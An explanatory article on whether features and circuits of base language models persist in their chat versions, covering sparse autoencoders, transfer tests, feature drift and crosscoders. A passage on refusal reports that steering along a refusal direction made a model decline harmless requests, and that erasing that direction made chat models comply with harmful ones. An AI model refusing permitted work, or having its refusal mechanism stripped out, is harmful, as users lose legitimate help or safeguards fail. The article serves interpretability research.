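# How much of a base model's features and circuits survives in its fine-tuned and chat versions

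## Base models, fine-tuned descendants and four senses of persistence

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, they run the network over trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to improve its predictions. The result is a base model. In fine-tuning, or post-training, they train the base model further on demonstrations, preferences or rewards so that it answers questions, follows instructions or works through problems step by step. Any model fine-tuned from a base model is a descendant of it. A chat model is a descendant that answers a user in turns, with special template tokens marking the start and end of each turn.

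Chat models behave very differently from their base models, but how much they differ internally is a separate question for interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a network represent and how they produce its output.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

A base model makes a poor assistant because it continues text, and much text that contains a question does not go on to answer it. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) observed in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that a base model may respond to a user's question by repeating it, generating more questions or adding background without answering.

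Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model in stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. The model learns to predict the responses token by token, much as in pretraining. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from a program that checks whether a sum is right or code passes its tests.

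Olmo 3, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how one base model can have several kinds of descendants. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a Think model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, an Instruct model that answers directly, and RL-Zero models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base, without demonstrations. They also included instruction data and reasoning traces in a late stage of the base model's training. A "base" model may therefore already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, and something it shares with its chat version need not have come from ordinary web pages.

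Fine-tuning usually takes much less compute than pretraining. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists the GPU-hours for every stage of Olmo 3. Training the 32-billion-weight base model took about 1.1 million hours. The Think model needed about 18,000 more for SFT and 96,561 for preference training and reinforcement learning, together roughly 9% of its total. The Instruct model shared that SFT and needed another 7,128 hours, which brings its fine-tuning to about 2% of its total. These figures exclude the experiments that preceded the final runs. The Think model's 9% overstates how much training took place, because 68,500 of those hours were spent generating answers to be scored. For the older OLMo 2, *mSFT* (2026) puts post-training at 0.3% to 0.5% of all training operations.

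There are exceptions, and they may be becoming more common. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's openly released Kimi K2.5 and reports that 85% of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. Findings about lightly tuned chat models may not apply to such a model.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Turning a text predictor into an assistant takes little extra training, perhaps because the base model already has most of the assistant's abilities. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, meaning here the training that makes it an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with users. They tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model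 on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. Human raters judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

Lin and colleagues had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts, then fed the base model the same text up to each position and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The two models differed mostly on greetings, transitions, disclaimers and refusals.

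This is good evidence that the base model contains the facts. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning changes little, because the base model was always continuing text written by the chat model. One or two tokens near the start can determine whether the model refuses, and therefore the rest of the response.

Other results contradict the hypothesis more directly. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. A handful of examples was enough to set the style, but scores on maths and multi-step questions kept rising with many more, and they called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that a base model given only the superficial part of alignment still performs worse than the fully aligned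 model, most clearly on grade-school maths and a test of truthfulness.

Part of the quarrel is over words like "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\},$$

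the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score when it has access to the model. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of weight changes. The hypothesis then amounts to the claim that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. On some tasks 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Getting the most out of a pretrained model, though, typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut the length by several orders of magnitude. On this account the base model already puts the performance within reach, and fine-tuning makes it far cheaper to get at.

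All of this concerns outputs. Two models can choose the same token by different computations, and a small internal change can flip an answer.

### Activations, features and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. At each token position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

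Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. The attention part brings in information from other token positions. The MLP part then transforms the information at each position, taking as input $h'_\ell$, the stream after the attention output is added. An activation is the vector of numbers at one layer and one position. For example, at the last word of "The capital of France is", a late-layer activation contains the information the network has gathered so far to predict "Paris".

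A feature is a concept that the model represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space. If a model has a feature for French, its activations lie further along that direction on French text than on English text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this linear picture as a useful approximation with known exceptions. It also describes the hypothesis that models represent many more features than their activation space has dimensions, which would help explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

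Researchers have a few standard ways of working with features:

- A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, such as whether the current word is a noun. A probe that works shows that the information is there. It does not show that the model uses it.
- Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding a French direction might make it reply in French.
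- Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding one from another. Suppose a researcher takes an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" and puts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation carried the location.

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a task. A standard example is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads (the units that move information between positions) that continthe repeated pattern in a text. One head tags each token with the token before it. The other finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, so that after "Mrs Abernathy … Mrs" the model predicts "Abernathy".

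### Finding a direction by subtraction

The simplest way to find a feature's direction needs two sets of inputs that differ in the concept of interest. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. They ran a chat model on both sets, recorded the activations $x(t)$ at a fixed layer and position for each request $t$, and subtracted one average from the other:

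$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t).$$

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as being instructions in English, largely cancels out. The researchers computed one candidate at every layer for each template token between the end of the request and the start of the reply. They kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on separate requests.

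When the researchers added $r$ to its activations, a Gemma chat model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. When they instead erased the component along $r$, chat models complied with harmful requests. The pattern held in 13 chat models. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may not be a model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

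In a chat model, harmful requests are also the ones it refuses, so the subtraction mixes the harmfulness of the request with the model's upcoming refusal. This complicates comparisons with base models, where the same subtraction also yields a direction, but what it represents is less clear because base models do not refuse consistently.

### Sparse autoencoders

Subtraction finds only a concept that the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for many at once. It is a small network, separate from the language model, that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use a common version with two equations:

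$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ maps an activation $x$, minus an offset $b_{\text{dec}}$, to one number for each dictionary entry, or latent. TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction, and the decoder multiplies the directions by their latents' numbers and adds them up to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$. Galichin and colleagues used 65,536 latents and $k = 100$, so each reconstruction used only about one latent in 650. This limit makes latents more likely to specialise, and many end up firing on something a person can name, such as Python code.

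A latent is an entry in a particular dictionary, and it may or may not match a real feature of the model. Barez and colleagues list the usual failures: latents that never fire, several latents for one concept, and general latents that don't fire in some cases because a more specific latent covers those cases.

### Four things that can persist

"The base model survives in the chat model" can mean at least four things. The chat model may have the same features, represented by the same directions. Those features may fire on the same inputs and just as strongly. The same components may be connected to carry information through the model. And the chat model may turn what it represents into an answer in the same way.

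To see that these come apart, imagine a base model with a direction for dangerous substances. It fires on passages about bleach and ammonia, two attention heads copy it to the end of the passage, and the late layers turn it into the language of warning labels. Fine-tuning could then leave any one of the four in place:

- The direction remains, but it now fires on requests for malware, reaches the end through other heads and produces a refusal.
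- The model picks out exactly the same passages as before, but along a new direction, which new heads carry and which ends in a refusal.
- The same two heads still copy information to the end of the passage, but they now carry the user's language, which decides the language of the reply.
- A judgement of danger still comes out as a warning label, though it now rests on a different direction, concerns different passages and arrives by a different route.

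These are extremes, and real fine-tuning is unlikely to change three of them completely and leave the fourth alone, but partial versions do occur. In a small Gemma 2 model, Galichin and colleagues used a dictionary trained on the base model to pick the 64 latents that fired most on harmful rather than harmless requests, once for the base model and once for its chat version. Only 5 latents were on both lists. Those on the chat model's list could control refusal, while those on the base model's list largely could not. The directions were already in the base model's dictionary, but fine-tuning had changed when they fire, which the researchers call feature drift.

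### Missing features and unused ones

A blind spot is a kind of input on which a model errs systematically because it does not represent some distinction, or represents it but does not use it. Suppose a model that checks prescriptions keeps approving doses written in milligrams that should be in micrograms. The feature may be missing, in which case the model's activations do not separate the two units in that context and a probe for the unit does no better than chance. Or the feature may be present but unused, in which case a probe identifies the unit almost perfectly and the model approves the dose anyway.

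The line between the two is less sharp than it sounds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point to theoretical work showing that a transformer's activations preserve, in principle, everything in its input. "Missing" must therefore mean that no simple readout can find the distinction, and using a more powerful probe may change how a case is classified.

Still, the difference matters to anyone who uses several descendants of one base to check each other. People may do this without knowing it. The newsletter SemiAnalysis reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same GPT-4o base. Suppose two models are checking prescriptions, and each misses one bad prescription in ten. If their errors are independent, one in a hundred gets past both. But if both miss the same ones because their base never formed the feature needed to catch them, one in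 ten still gets through, and the second check adds nothing.

If one descendant has a feature but does not use it to reach a verdict, fine-tuning may still have connected that feature to the verdict in another descendant, which can then catch the first one's mistakes. Even if no descendant uses the feature, a probe on the activations could flag the problem. But fine-tuning can also cause descendants to share mistakes, since two that learn from the same demonstrations may both learn to ignore something their base used. These cases can look the same in a list of the features two models share, so finding out whether descendants of one base make the same mistakes requires comparing the mistakes themselves.

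## Running a base model's sparse autoencoder on its chat model

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from the activations of one model. If a dictionary trained on a base model can also reconstruct the chat version's activations, the two models probably share many directions. Researchers call this a transfer test. It takes little compute, and several groups have run it on more than a dozen pairs of models. The results are mostly positive, but it is easy to conclude too much from them.

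### The test, worked through for Mistral-7B

Researchers train an SAE on the base model's activations at one layer. They then run the chat model on text, replace each activation $x$ at that layer with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and run the remaining layers on the result. This replacement is called splicing. There are two usual ways to score it.

One is the model's next-token loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. To put the loss on a scale, researchers also measure it with the activation set to zero, and compute

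$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{splice}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The other is explained variance, which looks only at the activations:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%. Always guessing the average scores zero, and a reconstruction worse than that scores below zero. Many papers report the remainder, the unexplained variance.

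In 2024, interpretability researchers trained one dictionary on Mistral-7B and another on its chat version. Each had about 131,000 latents and was trained on a middle layer's activations over 800 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code. On Pile text, the chat model's loss was 1.70 with the activation unchanged and 10.37 with it set to zero. Replacing the activation with the base dictionary's reconstruction gave a loss of 1.80, which recovers (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70), or 98.85%, of the loss increase caused by zeroing. The chat model's own dictionary did barely better, with a loss of 1.78.

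The group tested two smaller pairs in the same way:

| Model being run | Dictionary trained on | Clean loss | Loss after splicing | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B chat | chat | 1.70 | 1.78 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B chat | base | 1.70 | 1.80 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B base | base | 1.51 | 1.63 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B base | chat | 1.51 | 1.79 | 96.82% | 52.6% |
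| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | chat | 2.99 | 3.42 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | base | 2.99 | 3.23 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | chat | 3.13 | 3.19 | 99.40% | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | base | 3.13 | 10.12 | 25.32% | −1499% |

The base model's sparse autoencoder fails on the chat model for Gemma v1 2B. For the other two pairs, it does about as well as the chat model's own autoencoder when measured by loss, but clearly worse when measured by explained variance.

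### Why the two measures disagree

Explained variance counts every reconstruction error in proportion to its squared size, while the loss is affected only by errors that change the model's predictions. If fine-tuning adds something to the activations that has little effect on the next token, a base dictionary can fail to reconstruct it while barely increasing the loss.

For *Gemma Scope*, a release of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) had the 9-billion-parameter chat model write 1,024 responses and spliced in SAEs from the base and chat versions. The base SAEs raised the loss almost as little as the chat ones, but the gap in unexplained variance was larger. A simple difference in scale does not seem to explain that gap, because rescaling the chat activations to the base model's average size did not help. The researchers guessed that fine-tuning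 "re-weights" old features and also adds some new chat-specific ones that matter little for next-token prediction. Later accounts of transfer tend to mention the re-weighting but not the new features.

Loss recovered is also a very lenient scale, because zeroing the activation leaves a model that predicts no better than uniform guessing. Guessing uniformly among Mistral's 32,000 tokens gives a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.37. A reconstruction could therefore raise the loss from 1.70 to 2.57, more than halving the typical probability of the right token, and still score 90%.

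The loss that the splice adds is more informative than the loss recovered. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) compared a base dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with a copy they had trained further on chat data. On the chat model's own responses, the clean loss was 0.299. Across five layers, the base dictionary raised it to between 0.42 and 0.48, and the retrained copy raised it to between 0.32 and 0.34. The base dictionary recovered 98–99% of the loss, compared with 100% for the retrained copy, but it added about four to seven times as much loss. Yeo and colleagues did not think this mattered for finding features in prompts, and they may be right, but it would matter for measuring how much of the chat model the base dictionary misses.

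The choice of text also affects the results. On the small Qwen pair, the base dictionary explained less of the variance than the chat model's own dictionary but left the chat model with a *lower* loss. The test used pretraining text, which the untouched Qwen base model predicts much better than the chat model does (a loss of 2.29 against 2.99). On such text, a base dictionary that discards part of what fine-tuning added may do no harm, and may even help. Lieberum and colleagues similarly found that splicing in a base dictionary sometimes reduced the loss on user prompts, and pointed out that post-training does not teach a model to predict what users write.

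The chat model's own responses are a fairer test. Both dictionaries were trained only on the Pile. On responses to about 50 instructions, the Mistral chat model had a loss of 0.16 without a dictionary, 0.49 with the base dictionary and 0.46 with the chat dictionary. The base dictionary did nearly as well as the chat one, but both did poorly, roughly tripling the loss.

### Where transfer breaks down

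The table leaves out a few activations with unusually large norms (a vector's norm is its length). They made up about 0.2% of the Mistral chat model's activations, and nearly all came from newlines and the marker that opens a text. Including them lowers the base dictionary's explained variance from 60.9% to 32.2% on the Mistral chat model and from 59.2% to −160% on the Qwen chat model. Explained variance is based on squared errors, so a few very large errors dominate it. Including these activations raises Mistral's loss only slightly, from 1.80 to 1.84.

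The group repaired the Mistral base dictionary by training it on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, compared with the 800 million needed to train one from scratch. With the outliers included, the repaired dictionary explained 65.4% of the variance, close to the 69.4% explained by the chat model's own dictionary, and used slightly fewer latents per token. This is consistent with most latents needing only a small adjustment, though the group did not check whether the latents kept their meanings.

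Public collections of SAEs mostly avoid the problem by leaving such tokens out. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), both generations of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope exclude start, end and padding tokens, while Qwen-Scope filters out activations whose norm exceeds an unspecified threshold. This is reasonable, but a good average score then covers only ordinary tokens, and a few unusual positions can matter a lot in a chat model. Yeo and colleagues found that latents linked to refusal fire most strongly on the template tokens at the end of a prompt, which ordinary web text doesn't contain.

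Transfer fails on Gemma v1 2B even without the outliers. The base model's sparse autoencoder raises the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, and the chat model's autoencoder does even worse on the base model. The group attributed this to the two versions' weights, which differ far more than those of other base and chat pairs. Later Gemma models do not have the problem.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* extends the test to specialized models, with similarly mixed results. Splicing in an SAE trained on base Mistral-7B added 0.15 to the base model's loss and 0.16 to the loss of a version fine-tuned for mathematics, but explained variance fell from 68% to 58%. The two models' activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Individual latents also fired on much the same tokens, with an average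 correlation of 0.958.

For a Gemma v1 2B model fine-tuned on Python code, the added loss rose from 0.51 to 4.21, the cosine similarity was only 0.67 and the correlation for individual latents was 0.39. This is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks, because the Python model's developer had started from the chat version of Gemma v1 2B, so the damage may have come from the chat training rather than the Python. Both tests also used ordinary pretraining text, not maths problems or code. Even so, about a tenth of the latents had correlations above 0.8, so some latents can still work when the autoencoder as a whole fails.

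These results suggest that transfer depends on how much fine-tuning has changed the model. It may not hold for a descendant like Cursor's Composer 2.5, where most of the compute went into training after the base model.

How well a dictionary transfers also seems to depend on the layer's depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Dictionaries trained on the base model transferred well to the instruction-tuned version at five layers between the 1st and the 23rd. But at layer 27, the deepest tested, they affected the loss quite differently from dictionaries trained on the tuned model.

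*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a similar warning. It applied a base model's dictionary to the last layer of the Qwen3-1.7B chat model, using 549 prompts that the model had refused or answered wrongly. The dictionary explained only 50% of the variance, which the paper calls marginal. This could reflect fine-tuning or the difficulty of the layer or the prompts. An earlier check used activations from four layers too early and gave 82%, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the dictionary is attached at the right place. Despite the poor reconstruction, the dictionary was still useful, since intervening on latents chosen from it flipped the outcome in all 30 test cases.

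### Feature drift

Galichin and colleagues argue that base dictionaries transfer only partly because base and chat activations are nearly the same, and that fine-tuning also changes which of the existing features fire.

They studied six models, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. They trained the base dictionaries on 2 billion tokens of pretraining text, then changed one thing at a time. Switching from pretraining text to real chats, while still running the base model, increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%, for a total of 7–8%. The base dictionaries were about 9% worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models themselves. The chat dictionaries had only a quarter as much training data, so the gap might have been wider with equal amounts.

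So most of the degradation came from the text, not fine-tuning. The Qwen dictionaries hardly degraded, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. If so, we can learn little from the Qwen results about how chat training changes a model pretrained mostly on web pages.

To test the similarity explanation, they ran each base and chat model on identical tokens and kept only those where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13.0% of tokens at the early layers, 17.1% at the middle ones and 12.7% at the late ones. On these tokens they computed two ratios. The explained ratio is

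$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}\big(x_{\text{chat}}, \mathrm{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\big)}{\mathrm{MSE}\big(x_{\text{chat}}, x_{\text{base}}\big)},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. It compares the dictionary's error on the chat activation with the distance between the chat and base activations. If it is below 1, the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's activation is. The intersection ratio is

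$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|},$$

where $f_{\text{base}}$ and $f_{\text{chat}}$ are the sets of latents that fire on the same token in the two models.

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. For each activation 100 latents fire, so an intersection ratio of 0.1 means the two models share about 18 of them, and a ratio of 0.5 means they share about 67. Galichin and colleagues concluded that the base dictionary still covers the chat model's activations, but with different latents.

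This does show that similar activations aren't the full explanation. An explained ratio below 1 means that the dictionary captures at least part of what fine-tuning changed. But the remaining error is 30–70% as large as the change itself, so the dictionary may lack many of the directions involved in that change. The tokens are also a minority, selected because their activations differ, so one would expect the latents to differ too. On the other 83–87% of tokens, similar activations may be enough of an explanation.

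The intersection ratio can also make a new direction look like drift. This kind of SAE always returns 100 latents, so if fine-tuning created a completely new direction, the SAE would have no latent for it and would approximate it with a mixture of old ones. Galichin and colleagues recognise that a low ratio could reflect poor reconstruction, but they rule this out because the degradation is only 7–9%. That figure is an average over all tokens, so it doesn't show how large the degradation is on the tokens where the models diverge.

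### Recombined, or partly new?

Refusal gives a more concrete test, because researchers already know a direction in the chat model that controls it. For Gemma 2 2B, the base and chat lists of 64 latents described earlier had only 5 latents in common, and the latents on the chat list could control refusal. Galichin and colleagues also tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction by adding up the latent directions on each list. The result had a cosine similarity with the true direction of 0.51 for the chat model's list and 0.34 for the base model's.

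This is good evidence for drift. The latents come from a dictionary that was never trained on the chat model, and they affect that model's behavior. The small overlap between the lists is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the difference may come from the format. The researchers read the chat model at the last token of its template and the base model at a newline after the request.

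It is much weaker evidence that refusal contains nothing new, because a cosine of 0.51 accounts for only 26% (0.51²) of the direction's squared length. Much of the other 74% probably comes from latents outside the top 64, since the dictionary has more than 65,000. Yeo and colleagues used the whole of a different base dictionary for the same model and reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine of 0.86. Further training on chat data raised this to 0.98.

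A base dictionary contains most of the refusal direction but misses some of it. Fine-tuning may have created the missing part, or the base model may already have had it and the dictionary missed it because web text contains so few requests to refuse. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work in which dictionaries trained on base models, but with chat text, approximated refusal directions. This makes the second explanation more plausible for at least part of the gap.

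The claim that features are "recombined, not new" therefore goes further than the evidence. Existing features clearly fire in new places after fine-tuning, and base dictionaries have helped trace misaligned behaviour to features the base model already had. But a base dictionary is badly suited to showing whether fine-tuning also adds a smaller number of new features, because it has no entry for a direction it never learned. Dictionaries trained on both models at once can at least propose candidates, in the form of chat-only latents. Galichin and colleagues themselves describe drift as a "more complete, though not exhaustive" account of what fine-tuning does.

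### Same activations, different dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) gives a strong reason to doubt that a dictionary is a fair list of the model's features, which the argument so far has assumed. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights.

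To compare two dictionaries, they used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one with a unique partner in the other to maximize the average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on one of the MLPs in Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of features were shared. For a smaller dictionary on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no partner in any of the other eight.

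Many of the unmatched latents have clear meanings, such as one that fires on abbreviations in legal citations, but another run doesn't learn them. Two runs agreed less when the dictionaries were larger and more when training was longer. Dictionaries of the older ReLU type were more stable across runs than the TopK type that Galichin and colleagues used.

Comparing a dictionary trained on a base model with one trained on its chat version requires a baseline, which is the match rate between two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds. Suppose 30% of the latents match between the base and chat dictionaries. Two dictionaries trained on the same model might match no better, so this figure alone would not show that fine-tuning replaced most of the features. For the same reason, a latent's absence from a base dictionary is poor evidence that the base model lacks the feature.

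Running a single dictionary on both models, as in the transfer test, avoids this problem, but the number of latents that drift still depends on the particular dictionary.

Dictionaries can also perform alike without containing reproducible features, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). At one layer, dictionaries trained on 5 million randomly chosen tokens recovered 97.2% of the loss, and those trained on 50 million recovered 97.7%. This makes the repair of the Mistral dictionary with little training less impressive, since 5 million tokens may be enough to get a good loss even without much help from earlier training. The comparison is loose, because these dictionaries used well over a thousand latents per token and the repaired one used fewer than a hundred.

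Good reconstruction also doesn't show that two models use their features in the same way. A model can apparently lose half its weights and still produce activations that the original model's dictionary describes well. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied an existing dictionary for Gemma 3 1B to copies of the model with half their weights set to zero. With Wanda, a pruning method that tries to remove the weights that matter least to the activations, the unexplained variance rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 7.7%.

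Reconstruction quality also doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed how the model uses a feature. A dictionary would reconstruct a feature for dangerous substances equally well whether the later layers turned it into a warning label or a refusal. Splicing the reconstruction into the chat model shows that its later layers can use what the base dictionary preserves, but not that they use it the way the base model's later layers did.

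### Dictionaries for both versions of a model

A natural next step is to compare good dictionaries for the base and chat versions of the same model, using dictionaries that differ only in random seed as a control. The public releases only partly allow this.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for both the base and chat versions of Gemma 3, at five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion weights. They made the chat dictionaries by training the base dictionaries further on the chat models' responses to real prompts, partly because earlier transfer results suggested that most latents would survive. A latent in the chat dictionary therefore has an obvious counterpart in the base one, and a researcher can look up how it changed. But the two dictionaries resemble each other partly because one began as a copy of the other, so the resemblance is not independent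 evidence that the models share features. The release includes extra random seeds for some settings, which could supply part of the missing baseline.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Six are base models and the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, is a chat model, so the release doesn't cover both the base and chat versions of any model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries trained on Qwen3 chat models, two of which, with 1.7 and 8 billion weights, have base counterparts in *Qwen-Scope*. But the chat dictionaries were trained on a public collection of educational web pages and the base ones on Qwen's own pretraining data, so a comparison would mix the effects of fine-tuning with those of different text and separate training runs.

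## Dictionaries trained on both models: crosscoders and activation differences

Dictionaries trained separately differ even when they describe the same model, so it is hard to learn much about fine-tuning by comparing a base dictionary with a chat dictionary. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary from both models. Each latent gets one direction in the base model and another in the chat model, and a latent that only the chat model uses should have a base direction with a norm near zero. Researchers count these latents to estimate how much fine-tuning adds, but the early counts were badly inflated, and the corrected ones depend heavily on the method.

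### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. To compare a base model with its chat version, researchers run both on the same text and record the two activations, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$, at the same layer and token. From the pair, the crosscoder computes a single number for each latent $j$:

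$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big).$$

The vectors $e_j$ are encoder directions, $b_j$ is an offset, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The same number $f_j$ then goes into both reconstructions, where it multiplies a different direction for each model:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

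So a latent fires on the same tokens in both models by construction. Only its direction and the length of that direction can differ. Training minimises

$$\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \big( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \big).$$

The last term is an L1 penalty that grows with how strongly each latent fires and with the lengths of its direction vectors. It keeps the number of active latents small.

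Because the penalty adds the two lengths separately, it pushes many short directions to zero, which encourages latents that belong to only one model. Suppose a latent has a chat direction of length 1 and a base direction of length 0.1. The sum is 1.1, so the base direction adds 0.1. If the penalty instead treated the two directions as one long vector, the length would be $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$, and the base direction would add only about 0.005.

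Researchers sort the latents by comparing the two lengths. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left( \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\big)} + 1 \right),$$

which is 0 if only the base direction has any length, 0.5 if the lengths are equal and 1 if only the chat direction has any. They call a latent base-only below 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only above 0.9. A chat-only latent therefore has a base direction less than a fifth as long as its chat direction.

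### The first counts

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative lengths fell into three clear clusters. Between 4,000 and 5,000 latents belonged only to the base model, a similar number belonged only to the fine-tuned model, and the remaining 99% or so were shared. Nearly all the shared latents pointed in much the same direction in both models. But for a few thousand, the two directions were unrelated or even opposed, and the researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way.

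Some base-only latents fired on conversations with assistants that behave unlike Claude, such as a smartphone assistant. But most latents exclusive to either model had no immediately clear interpretation.

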